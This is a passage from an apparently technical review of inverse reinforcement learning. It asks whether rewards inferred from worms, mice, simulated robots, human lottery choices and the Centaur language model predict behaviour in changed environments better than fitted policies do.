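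This order is surprising, because planning requires an accurate map and a planner has a better one in later trials. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning takes effort, and that people fall back on stored predictions once these are good enough. However, later trials also started from places that required longer and more complicated routes. People may have planned short routes and relied on stored predictions for long ones, however well they knew the layout.

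This was not a strict test of prediction in a changed environment, because De Cothi and colleagues estimated each learner's discount factor and learning rate from the same individual's behavior in these mazes, and the learners kept learning throughout. The results show which kind of learner rats and people most resemble as they adapt. They are weaker evidence of how well any of the learners would have predicted the first run in an unseen layout.

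It is also less clear what the rats found rewarding. All three learners were based on the assumption that the animal wanted only to reach the goal quickly, but rats spent more time than people along the edge of the floor. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that rats also care about avoiding predators and finding safe places to groom, which might explain why all the learners fitted rats less well than people.

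### Predicting an animal that acts from habit

In Packard and McGaugh's experiment, a well-trained rat leaves the north arm, turns right and eats on both day 7 and day 14. A modeler who doesn't know how long the rat has been training would infer the same reward from both days with IRL. That reward correctly predicts the rat's behavior in the test on day 8 but not on day 16, although the rat is hungry and wants the food both times. So an inferred reward can be correct and still mispredict behavior after a change, because the animal's choices no longer depend on that reward.

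The fitted policy is then more than a convenient summary, because a habit in Hull's sense is itself a policy. The food reward explains why the rat learned the turn, but not why it makes the turn today. A rat that keeps pressing for food that makes it sick may likewise have wanted the food while it was learning. It refuses the pellets when the experimenter offers them directly, which shows that it no longer values them even though it still presses.

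The modeler could combine a planner with a fitted policy, as Wise and colleagues did for people's predictions of a predator. But the weight on the planner would have to be high after one week in the plus maze and low after two. The modeler can't estimate this weight from the rats' runs in the unchanged maze, so they have to use a test such as the one with a new starting arm, and then assume that other rats with the same training have the same weight.

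A planner's predictions need a different correction for an animal with a successor representation. The animal should respond to spoiled food at once, as the planner predicts. After a wall moves, the planner will overestimate the animal's performance on the first runs and become more accurate as the animal explores. It will also overestimate performance if the food moves to a place the animal's usual routes never reach, because the animal's stored predictions include no visits there.

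A reward can sometimes predict behavior better after a large change in the environment than after a small one. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, which lacked the surroundings that set off the habit, the strength of that habit no longer predicted how much stale popcorn people ate.

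## Have rewards inferred from animals been tested in changed environments?

Experimenters who spoil a rat's food or block its path already know what the rat wants, so their experiments mainly test the planner. IRL is most useful when nobody knows what the animal wants, for example when a mouse spends a night wandering through a maze. Researchers have inferred rewards from such animals and checked them in several ways, usually by predicting recordings left out of the fit. In the main studies of worms and labyrinth mice, those recordings came from the same environment as the recordings used for fitting. These are only a few of the studies that apply IRL to animals, and other researchers may have tested inferred rewards in a changed environment.

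### Worms on a temperature gradient

A *C. elegans* worm that has lived at 20°C with plenty of food heads for 20°C when put on a plate that is warmer at one end than the other. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used IRL to find out how it gets there. They started 80 to 150 worms at a time in the middle of a plate 14 cm long and tracked them for an hour. The three plates ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C, and 20 to 26°C.

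The state in their model consists of the temperature the worm feels, $T$, and how fast that temperature is changing, $dT$. It leaves out the worm's position, because a worm can't know where on the plate it is. Worms tend to keep crawling in the same direction, and the model describes this drift by a probability $P(s' \mid s)$ of passing from state $s$ to state $s'$. The worm earns a reward $r(s)$ in each state and pays a cost that grows as its movements depart from the drift. The best policy then has a simple form:

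$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto P(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}$$

Here $v(s')$ is the value of the next state. Suppose a drifting worm is equally likely to become slightly warmer or slightly cooler. If the warmer state's value is 0.2 higher, the worm warms up 55% of the time.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for neighboring states that differed sharply in value. The reward follows from the values:

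$$r(s) = v(s) - \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}$$

Adding the same constant to every value leaves this reward unchanged, so enough recordings determine a single reward. At the T-junction, by contrast, the modeler could choose one number freely for each state. Yamaguchi and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that they know how an indifferent worm would move. The second assumption is riskier. If worms turn around by reflex when they cool down, the model's drift omits the reflex, and the reflex will appear in the inferred reward as a liking for warmth.

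For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was 20°C with no change in temperature. Colder worms favored warming and hotter worms favored cooling, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. Worms also tended to stay at a constant temperature even away from 20°C, which they call isothermal migration. They checked these results in four ways:

| Check | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|
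| Compare with a model that uses only the temperature, by cross-validation | The model with both quantities predicted the next state better (p = 0.0002) | Held-out parts of the same recordings |
| Simulate worms that start at 15, 20 and 25°C | Most gathered around 20°C | Nothing, since the recordings cover these temperatures |
| Repeat the inference on 1,000 shuffled temperature records | Both strategies were stronger in the real records (p < 0.001) | Nothing, since this tests whether chance could produce the strategies |
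| Repeat the inference on worms without certain chemical-sensing neurons | Both strategies appeared again | Another strain on the same gradients |

None of these checks changed the environment, and none compared the model with a fitted policy. Yamaguchi and colleagues show a single value function for the well-fed worms, so they probably pooled the data from the three plates, though they don't say so. They don't report fitting the model to two gradients and predicting behavior on the third.

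That prediction would have been a weak test anyway. All three plates had the same slope, about 0.45°C per centimeter, so a worm crawling at a given speed and angle feels the same rate of temperature change on each. The coldest and hottest plates together cover every temperature on the middle one. In terms of $T$ and $dT$, the middle plate therefore adds little beyond a new starting place. A plate with twice the slope would be a better test, because the same crawl would change the temperature twice as fast.

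The isothermal strategy comes closest to a prediction about a new environment. In earlier experiments, worms on plates where the temperature changes outward from the center crawled in circles, which kept their temperature constant. On Yamaguchi and colleagues' plates, lines of constant temperature are straight, and the inferred values favored following them. A worm on a circular gradient has to keep turning to do the same, so the circles follow from the inferred strategy. But Yamaguchi and colleagues knew about the circles beforehand and didn't simulate a circular plate to see how closely the model would match them. Such a simulation would have to keep $r$ but recalculate $v$, because the old $v$ depends on the dynamics of the original plate.

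The experiment also varied the worms' food. Starved worms avoided 20°C, and Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred a separate value function for them, which dipped at that temperature and showed no sign of directed migration. The two functions describe how fed and starved worms differ, but the function for fed worms could not have predicted what the starved ones would do.

### Mice in a dark labyrinth

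Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, left mice undisturbed for a night in a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty, and a port at one dead end gave them water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not thirsty and had no port. The thirsty mice learned the route to the water, which required six correct three-way choices, after about ten successes. But the mice spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring. They kept exploring long after they had learned the route, and even when there was no water to find.

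Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, inferred rewards from these recordings that could change during a trip:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map" with one number for each of the 127 places, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map $t$ seconds into the trip. The weights can change only gradually. With two maps and trips of about 20 seconds, this takes 294 numbers, compared with 2,540 if every place had its own reward at every second.

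For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which the mice used as their home. The water map mattered more at first, and the home map did after about six seconds. For the other cohort, the method found a home map and an "explore" map with a low reward at home and high rewards at many other places.

The model predicted held-out trips much better than a random policy and better than two IRL methods with fixed rewards. Ashwood and colleagues graph the gains in bits per decision. Two of their choices made the test easier, though. They selected about 200 similar trips per cohort with a clustering algorithm, so the 20% they held out resembled the 80% they fitted. They also used the held-out trips to choose the number of maps.

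The comparison did not include a fitted policy. One would have been a natural addition, because Rosenberg and colleagues had already built models that predict a mouse's next choice from its earlier ones. The best of these left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, a figure they proposed as a benchmark. A random choice among three options has 1.58 bits, so the best predictions removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty. The 1.24-bit benchmark can't be compared directly with Ashwood and colleagues' scores, because Ashwood's team selected similar trips.

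A reward that depends on elapsed time is also unlikely to predict behavior in a changed maze. Each step in the model takes one second and the water is six choices from the entrance, so the reward for home overtakes the reward for water at about the time a direct run reaches the port. In these recordings, the six-second mark and the mouse's drink nearly coincide. If the route were twice as long, the inferred reward would predict that mice turn back halfway, but if thirst drives them, they would carry on to the water.

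Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the reward change without tying it to a clock. In their model, SWIRL, the mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward, and its chance of switching depends on where it is. The reward can depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one. They applied SWIRL to 238 recordings of thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, without first selecting similar trips. They found separate modes for water, home and exploring.

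The full model predicted held-out recordings better than versions without one or both additions, and better than standard IRL with a single reward. Versions that took three or four places into account did even better. Ke and colleagues again plot the gains. Their labyrinth comparison does not include a fitted policy.

In the explore mode, Ke and colleagues inferred a reward of 1.0 for leaving the water port, 0.4 for staying there, and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. They point out that this fits a port that gives water only every 90 seconds, since a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying.

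But potential shaping can change these rewards without changing the policy in this mode. If the port has a potential of 0.3 and every other place has a potential of 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward becomes 0.97 for arriving, 0.70 for leaving and 0.37 for staying. Arriving is now rewarded more than leaving, so the recordings can't show that mice prefer leaving the port to reaching it.

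The inferred rewards also have the 90-second rule built in. If the port gave water continuously, a thirsty mouse would have good reason to stay, but a model with a reward for leaving would still predict that it leaves.

### Rewards for places and rewards for features

A reward for a numbered place can predict behavior after some changes to the same maze. Suppose the modeler gives the left arm of a T-junction a reward of 1 because the food is there. If the floor starts carrying the animal into the opposite arm four times in five, this reward predicts 6.3% left turns, the same as a reward for food. If the food moves to the right arm, the place reward still predicts 98.9% left turns, but the food reward does not. A different maze has no left arm with that number, so the place reward predicts nothing there.

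In a maze with loops, a reward assigned to places can also predict which detour an animal will take around a blocked passage. The labyrinth branches like a tree, with only one route between any two places, so blocking a passage would cut off part of it. To create a choice of routes, an experimenter would have to open a passage between two branches.

This change would distinguish the two labyrinth models. Ashwood and colleagues assign a reward to every place, so their planner can calculate whether the new passage is worth taking. Ke and colleagues assign rewards to moves from one place to another. No mouse has ever moved through the new passage, so the recordings don't determine the reward for doing so. The more detailed rewards help their model fit the old maze but leave it without a prediction for the altered one.

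The table assumes that the mice know about each change and would still want water.

| Change to the labyrinth | Reward for each place | Reward for each move | Reward for water, home and new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a passage between branches | Mice use it if it shortens their route | No prediction for the passage | Mice use it if it shortens their route |
| Move the water port | Mice go to the old port | Mice go to the old port | Mice go to the new port |
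| Build a different labyrinth | No prediction | No prediction | Mice look for water and explore |

Rewards for features do better in the table because the same features exist in other environments. The worms' reward is for a feature, temperature, which every plate has. According to Ke and colleagues, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) used IRL to identify which environmental features shearwaters, a kind of seabird, prefer along their routes. A modeler could apply such a reward to a coast where nobody had tracked the birds.

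Finding the right features is the hard part. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) write the reward of labyrinth mice as a weighted sum of features of states and actions. But they extract the features from how behavior unfolds in the recordings, so it isn't clear what would count as the same feature in a second maze. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that using a separate reward for every place limits their method. They suggest training a neural network to describe each place by a few numbers, so that the reward could generalize between places.

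Rewards are also hard to infer when features always occur together. The water port is at a dead end six choices from home, so a mouse that likes remote dead ends would have the same favorite place as one that likes water. The recorded trips alone may not be enough to distinguish the two. The second cohort, which had no port, helps because those mice valued the port's location no more than the average place.

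A reward for novelty could account for most of what the mice do. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of $w$ the first time it enters a place, $w/2$ the second time and $w/3$ the third. This reward applies to any maze, and the modeler needs to estimate only $w$. In a new labyrinth, it predicts that the mouse will head for parts it hasn't seen. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice's choices depend partly on their recent choices, in a way that makes the search efficient. Such a rule, like alternating left and right turns, would also make the search of a new labyrinth efficient without any reward for novelty.

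### A test with recordings that already exist

The two cohorts of mice ran through the same maze, but only one was thirsty and had water. A modeler could fit a reward to the thirsty mice, set the reward for water to zero, and predict the other cohort's behavior. This would test whether the rest of the reward still predicts behavior when one goal disappears, much as feeding a rat before a test does.

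Ashwood and colleagues fitted the cohorts separately, and their results suggest that the prediction would have failed. Without the water map, the thirsty mice's reward is nearly flat at the start of a trip, so the planner would make them wander at random and then return home. The mice without water had a stronger motive to set out, because their explore map made home unattractive and a nearby place very attractive.

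The failure may come from the choice of trips rather than from the mice. The clustering algorithm picked similar trips by the thirsty mice, apparently to the water and back. Ke and colleagues used long, unselected recordings of the same cohort and found an explore mode. A fairer test would therefore be to remove the water mode from their model and predict the second cohort's behavior. This would need a rule for what a mouse does when it would otherwise have sought water. It would also need a comparison with a policy fitted to the thirsty mice, which would keep predicting trips to a water port that isn't there.

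### Comparing a reward with a fitted policy

Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL with fitted policies on another set of recordings, in which mice moved around an empty arena. Software had divided their movements into short units called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. In SWIRL, the state is the current syllable and the action is the choice of the next one. The fitted policies were two versions of the autoregressive hidden Markov model, which neuroscientists often use to divide behavior into segments. For each hidden mode, this model learns which syllables tend to follow which.

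All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out recordings better than both competitors. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behavior.

That conclusion goes too far. As they explain, the simplest version of SWIRL reduces to the competing model when each action fully determines the next state, as it does here. Each mode's reward produces a table of how likely each syllable is to follow another. The competing model can learn such a table directly, so SWIRL's advantage can't come from goals that a table is unable to express. It probably comes from how the models were estimated, perhaps because planning smooths the table and reduces overfitting.

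It is also unclear what a changed environment would mean for this model. The model doesn't include the arena, so a larger arena or a new object wouldn't change its predictions. An experimenter could remove an action, for example by lowering the ceiling until the mice can't rear up, but this would reveal nothing about what the mice want, just as closing off a turn at the T-junction did not.

The arena recordings also include dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists associate with reward, so inferred rewards can be compared with it. In two of SWIRL's five modes, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine fluctuations at 0.40 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of recordings to infer a distribution for each reward, then compares its average and spread with those of the dopamine signal.

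These correlations are evidence that the inferred rewards relate to something in the brain. But a reward inferred from syllables tends to be high for common sequences, as the repetition reward is at the T-junction. If dopamine is also high during common sequences, for instance because it strengthens habits, the correlation would appear even if the mice had no goals. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by rewarding a rare sequence and checking whether the dopamine signal and the inferred reward change together before the sequence becomes common.

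### What the animal wants and what it believes

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) extended IRL to mice hunting crickets and mice learning a labyrinth with cues. The hunting mice switched between a few objectives during each trial. In the labyrinth, the inferred rewards changed as the mice learned. The models predicted held-out actions in both tasks and generated long stretches of behavior that resembled the mice's actual behavior in important respects.

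A reward that changes during learning has two possible meanings. At the T-junction, suppose an animal turns left in 80% of its early runs and 98.9% of its later ones. If the modeler assumes that the animal always knew where the food was, the food must have been worth 0.31 early on and 1 later. But the food may have been worth 1 all along, with the animal only 65% sure at first that it was on the left. With $p$ as the animal's confidence, the difference in value between the arms is

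$$0.9\,p - 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9\,(2p - 1)$$

which is about 0.28 for $p = 0.654$, the same as for certain food worth 0.31.

The two accounts make different predictions if the experimenter shows the animal the food in the left arm just before an early run. An animal that barely wants the food should still turn left 80% of the time, while one that was only unsure should turn left 98.9% of the time. Changing what the animal knows can distinguish wants from beliefs, just as changing the maze distinguishes one reward from another.

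Inverse rational control tries to estimate both from behavior. It assumes that the animal can't see the full state and keeps a belief $b(s)$, a probability for each state it might be in. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the belief becomes

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

where $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of that observation in state $s'$. The animal then plans with its belief in place of the state. It may be wrong about $T$ and $O$, and the modeler estimates its version of them along with its reward. The method treats the animal as rational given its assumptions, so apparently foolish behavior can come from a mistaken belief. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues used a version of it on the simulated firefly-catchers mentioned earlier.

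The labyrinth's water port shows how this could help with prediction. A mouse can't see whether the port has refilled. Suppose it believes the port has a 1/90 chance of refilling each second. It would then expect a 28% chance of finding water 30 seconds after a drink, and a 63% chance after 90 seconds. The port is actually always empty after 30 seconds and ready after 90, but a mouse might not learn this exactly. Such a model needs no reward for leaving the port, because the mouse leaves when it expects no water there and returns once the chance of a drink justifies the trip.

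If the experimenter shortens the wait from 90 seconds to 10 and gives the mouse time to notice, the belief-based model predicts that the mouse will wait at the port or come back much sooner. Ke and colleagues' model predicts that it will leave as readily as before, because its reward for leaving stays the same. They mention uncertainty about the state as a possible extension of SWIRL, and this experiment would test how much that extension matters.

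## Can a fitted policy predict behavior in a new environment too?

The test of an inferred reward assumes that a fitted policy will fail after a change. It did fail at the T-junction, but only because the policy was a single number, 98.9% left. A fitted policy can use more than the animal's position, such as where the food is, and it can learn from records of many environments. Researchers have tested inferred rewards and fitted policies in new environments, in simulated robotics and in studies of human choice, and the fitted policy sometimes does about as well.

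### Robots with damaged legs

Simulated robots make a convenient test because researchers write the true reward themselves. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called the ant to run forward and recorded its movements. They then fitted two kinds of model to the recordings without the reward.

The fitted policy came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A classifier learns to tell the expert's movements from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy until the classifier gives every movement a 50% probability of being the expert's. At that point the classifier can't serve as a reward.

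Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), builds the classifier around the sum

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with $h$ as the potential. They absorb whatever depends on the training dynamics and leave $g$, a reward that depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the environment's states are sufficiently connected.

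They shrank and disabled two of the ant's front legs, then ran GAIL's policy on the damaged ant unchanged and trained a new policy on the damaged ant with the inferred reward. To estimate the best achievable score, they also trained a third policy on the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward earned 315.5, the one trained on the inferred reward earned 130.3, and GAIL's policy earned −58.8. The ant trained on the inferred reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, while the ant running GAIL's policy didn't move forward at all.

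In a separate benchmark on a healthy ant, GAIL scored 1,359, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 1,089, and the expert scored 1,538. Someone who compared the two models only on the healthy ant would have chosen GAIL's policy.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the damaged-ant test in *f-IRL*. Their new IRL method scored 141.1 and an older one scored 145.5. Their table lists −29.9 for the moved policy, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for a maze task, so it looks like a copying error.

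*OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) used three changed environments: a maze whose barrier moved from left to right, an ant with legs twice as long, and an ant with shortened front legs. The methods DAC and OPOLO learn only a policy.

| What they carried over | Maze | Longer legs | Shortened front legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (DAC) | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| Policy (OPOLO) | −36.0 | −23.5 | −47.2 |
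| Reward (AIRL) | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| Reward (f-IRL) | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| Reward (OPIRL) | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

On a scale where the transferred DAC policy scores 0% and the true reward scores 100%, OPIRL's reward scores 75% in the maze, 37% with longer legs and 86% with shortened legs. But in the maze, both transferred policies outperformed two of the three inferred rewards. On the damaged ant, AIRL's reward closed half of the gap in Fu and colleagues' experiment but only 4% in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment. Hoshino and colleagues attribute the failures in the maze partly to too little training.

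Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, describe another way such a reward can go wrong. The classifier trains against a policy that keeps improving, and by the end it may no longer score an unskilled one accurately. A new policy trained from scratch starts out unskilled, so it would then get misleading rewards. An inferred reward can therefore fail after a change because of how the modeler estimated it, even if the agent pursues a reward.

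### What the moved policies lacked

These experiments favored the rewards, because each came with fresh training in the new environment, while the policies were applied to a new body or maze without any. The training is legitimate, since a planner needs to know the new dynamics, but the policies could have had some too. The robot could move its altered legs at random, learn which commands now produce which movements, and use this to reproduce the recorded body movements, all without a reward. This might work for the ant with longer legs, but it would probably fail for the ant with two useless legs, because its old gait is no longer possible.

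The scores also measure how well a robot performs, not how well a model predicts the expert's behavior. The recorded expert never ran on damaged legs. Two ants might earn the same reward with different gaits, and only one would match what the expert would have done.

These experiments are several years old, and their policies learned from a single body. In the more recent simulations by Villin and colleagues, the inferred reward outperformed the cloned policy only when the reward was inferred from several environments and the policy was still trained on just one.

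### New people and new lotteries

Economists have run a more even comparison on human choices. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, collected data from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. The participants had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two prizes, meaning the sure amount they considered as good as each lottery.

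Two of the models were economic. Expected utility theory, which had one parameter here, assumes that people average the utilities of the prizes. Cumulative prospect theory, which had four, also allows for people misjudging probabilities. The other two were flexible machine-learning methods, a random forest (the average of many decision trees) and kernel regression. They map a lottery directly to a response without using utilities, so they are fitted policies in the sense used here. All four models were trained on the same data.

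When the researchers trained and tested on the same group, both flexible methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

Then they trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are more predictable than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the test group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest, which is the fitted policy here, transferred as well as prospect theory in its best cases but had much larger errors in its worst cases.

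Flexibility alone doesn't explain the bad cases. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people judged almost exactly the same 27 lotteries. Among these groups, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. So the fitted policies predicted the judgments of new people as well as the economic models did. They failed when the lotteries changed, which, unlike a change of people, is a change of environment.

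Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has seen one response: a person values an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3. A decision tree learns to answer 3. An expected utility model with utility $z^{0.576}$ for an amount $z$ fits the response as well, since

$$\left(0.5 \times 10^{0.576}\right)^{1/0.576} \approx 3$$

If the next person values the same lottery at \$4, both models are off by \$1. Now suppose the lottery pays \$20 with a probability of 10% and \$10 otherwise, and someone values it at \$11. The tree still answers 3, and the utility model answers 10.9. (Andrews and colleagues give 10.8, but from a parameter that doesn't reproduce the original \$3.)

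The tree fails because nothing in it connects the two lotteries. A different fitted rule would do better. When the chance of the higher prize was 50%, the first person's price lay 30% of the way from the lower prize to the higher one. A rule that scales this percentage in proportion to the chance gives 6% for a chance of 10%, and so predicts \$10.60. But this rule is also a preference model. It describes a person who values money in proportion to its amount and treats every chance of the better prize as 40% smaller than it is. The closer a fitted policy comes to generalizing correctly, the harder it is to distinguish from a theory of what people want.

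A policy can also learn the connection from wider data. Three of the 44 groups judged lotteries that all offered the same pair of prizes. A simple rule predicted that the random forest's transfer error would be 5.47 times that of prospect theory when it trained on one of these groups, and 1.43 times when it trained on any other group. Training on three groups also narrowed the gap between the two models.

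The T-junction shows why varied recordings help. Suppose a fitted policy has the food's side as an input. In the original recordings the food is always on the left, so "turn left" and "turn towards the food" fit equally well, just as the left-turn reward and the food reward did. If some recordings come from the swapped maze, only the second rule fits, and the policy will predict turns at a junction it has never seen without needing a reward or a planner.

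### A language model trained on experiments

Flexible predictors have improved a lot. According to Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, machine learning can now predict bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models can.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Marcel Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), introduced Centaur, a version of the large language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and a participant's responses so far, and gives probabilities for the next response. It has no explicit reward or planner, so it is a fitted policy with an unusually detailed description of the state.

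The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur predicted responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. That comparison tested held-out prediction, since it used new participants in the experiments Centaur was trained on. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides a more relevant test. It scores Centaur and smaller models trained in a similar way on Psych-201, a collection of experiments that were not in the training data. The table converts some of these scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the response a participant made.

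| Experiment | Centaur | Best smaller model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from experience and description | 66% | 68% | 50% |
| Loss aversion | 60% | 61% | 50% |
| Two-step task, 2022 data | 63% | 79% | 25% |
| Two-step task, 2019 data | 63% | 63% | 50% |
| Exploring or exploiting | 77% | 77% | 50% |

All the scores are above chance, so a fitted policy can predict behavior to some extent in experiments outside its training data. The scores don't show that it predicts as well as a model with a reward, because they include no results for such a model and no estimate of the best achievable score.

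It is also unclear how new the experiments are. Two of the five use the same task, in which people make two choices in a row and the first affects which second choice they face. A policy that has learned one version of a task may need to generalize very little to predict another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends Centaur to use a person's behavior on one task when predicting their behavior on another. It improved on Centaur even on tasks outside its additional training, but by less than on tasks from families it had trained on. Centaur showed a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

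Centaur also predicts from a participant's earlier responses. If an animal turns right on its first ten runs after the arms of the T-junction swap, a policy of this kind can predict a right turn on the eleventh by continuing the pattern. This amounts to refitting, which a cross-environment test does not allow. Only the first response after the change gives a clean comparison, because the participant has not yet shown how they respond to it.

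### What the critics dispute

Researchers at Zhejiang University argue in *National Science Open* that Centaur probably overfitted, learning patterns in the answers rather than what the tasks required, according to The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. A direct way to check is to remove the instructions. People who don't know a task's goal will behave differently, so a model that still predicts the original responses must be relying on something other than the instructions.

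Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These results are evidence against the claim that Centaur works like a mind. They are weaker evidence against its predictions of choices, which can be right even if the process behind them is nothing like a person's.

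*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur has only one task, continuing a story about a participant. On this account, all 160 experiments are the same task with different text. The paper concludes that Centaur isn't a general model of cognition, although it may well be a good predictor. For the comparison with inferred rewards, this would mean that an experiment can be a new environment for the participant but not for the model.

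For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Live Science asked the *Nature* authors about the Zhejiang critique but had no response by publication.

Even if Centaur's predictions hold up, they would not be clear evidence against rewards. Instructions often state the goal, such as winning as many points as possible, and a model that reads them and predicts choices that win points may be doing something close to planning inside its network. Researchers could test this by changing only the goal in the instructions, for example from winning points to losing them, and running the same experiment with new participants.

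### Policies that act on a belief

A policy can cope with some surprises without instructions or enormous amounts of data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied monkeys and trained neural networks that were pushed unexpectedly while navigating. A fitted policy can still work after a push if it acts on an updated belief about where the goal is.

Suppose someone is heading for a target 3 m straight ahead when a push moves them 1 m to the right. They will miss the target by 1 m if their policy is a fixed sequence of movements. But if their policy is to steer towards where they believe the target is, and they sense the movement, they will now believe it is about 18° to the left and 3.2 m away. Following the same policy, they will turn 18° left and reach the target without planning a new route.

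The push changes the agent's position but not the effects of its actions, so it is like restarting from a new position mid-run. The theorem on starting states implies that a policy covering every position already specifies what the agent does there. A correct prediction after a push therefore shows that the agent keeps track of its position, but not that it plans. If the experimenter instead put a wall between the agent and the target, the same policy would steer the agent into the wall, while a planner would go around it.

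### What a fair comparison needs

The fitted policy and the reward model should learn from the same data, so if one sees ten mazes, the other should see the same ten. Centaur had already been trained as a language model, which favored the fitted policy, while the robots with inferred rewards got extra practice in the new environment, which favored the reward model.

The fitted policy should also be a strong baseline. It should receive all the information the planner has about the new environment, such as where the food is and which passages are open, and its designer should put as much effort into it as into the reward model.

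The score then has to take into account that some behavior is harder to predict than other behavior. Let $L$ be the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choices the animals made. A useful score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{chance}}}{L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{chance}}}$$

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for the best achievable prediction.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 80% of animals turn left at a junction, also when they start from a new place, and that 80% turn right once the arms swap. The best prediction after the swap is 80% right, which gives $L_{\text{best}} = 0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.500$. Guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$. A reward model that predicts 70% right turns has

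$$L = 0.8 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.3 = -0.526$$

and a score of $0.167/0.193$, or 87%. Two fitted policies predict 30% and 65% right turns. All three models have learned from the same recordings of several mazes, and all predict 80% left turns before the swap.

| Model (invented numbers) | Unchanged maze | New starting place | Arms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Policy that takes in only the junction | 100% | 100% | −177% |
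| Policy that also takes in the food's position | 100% | 100% | 72% |

The first two columns don't distinguish the models, so the experimenter needs a change for which their predictions differ. After the swap, the reward model predicts much better than the simple policy, which does worse than guessing, but only slightly better than the stronger policy. It would take about 6 first runs, each by a different animal, to favor the reward model over the simple policy by 20 to 1, and about 105 to favor it by that much over the stronger policy.

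An experimenter could look for a change under which the reward and the stronger policy predict more clearly different behavior. If that policy has learned to turn towards the food, a floor that usually carries the animal into the arm opposite the one it turns towards would work, provided that no such floor appeared in the recordings.

The best achievable score is an estimate. Andrews and colleagues used the lowest error among models fitted directly to the new data, so their estimate depends on which models they included. With simple choices, an experimenter can instead put many animals through the same situation and use the frequencies of their choices, as in the example. But these frequencies average over differences between animals, so a model that accounted for each animal's preferences could score above 100%.
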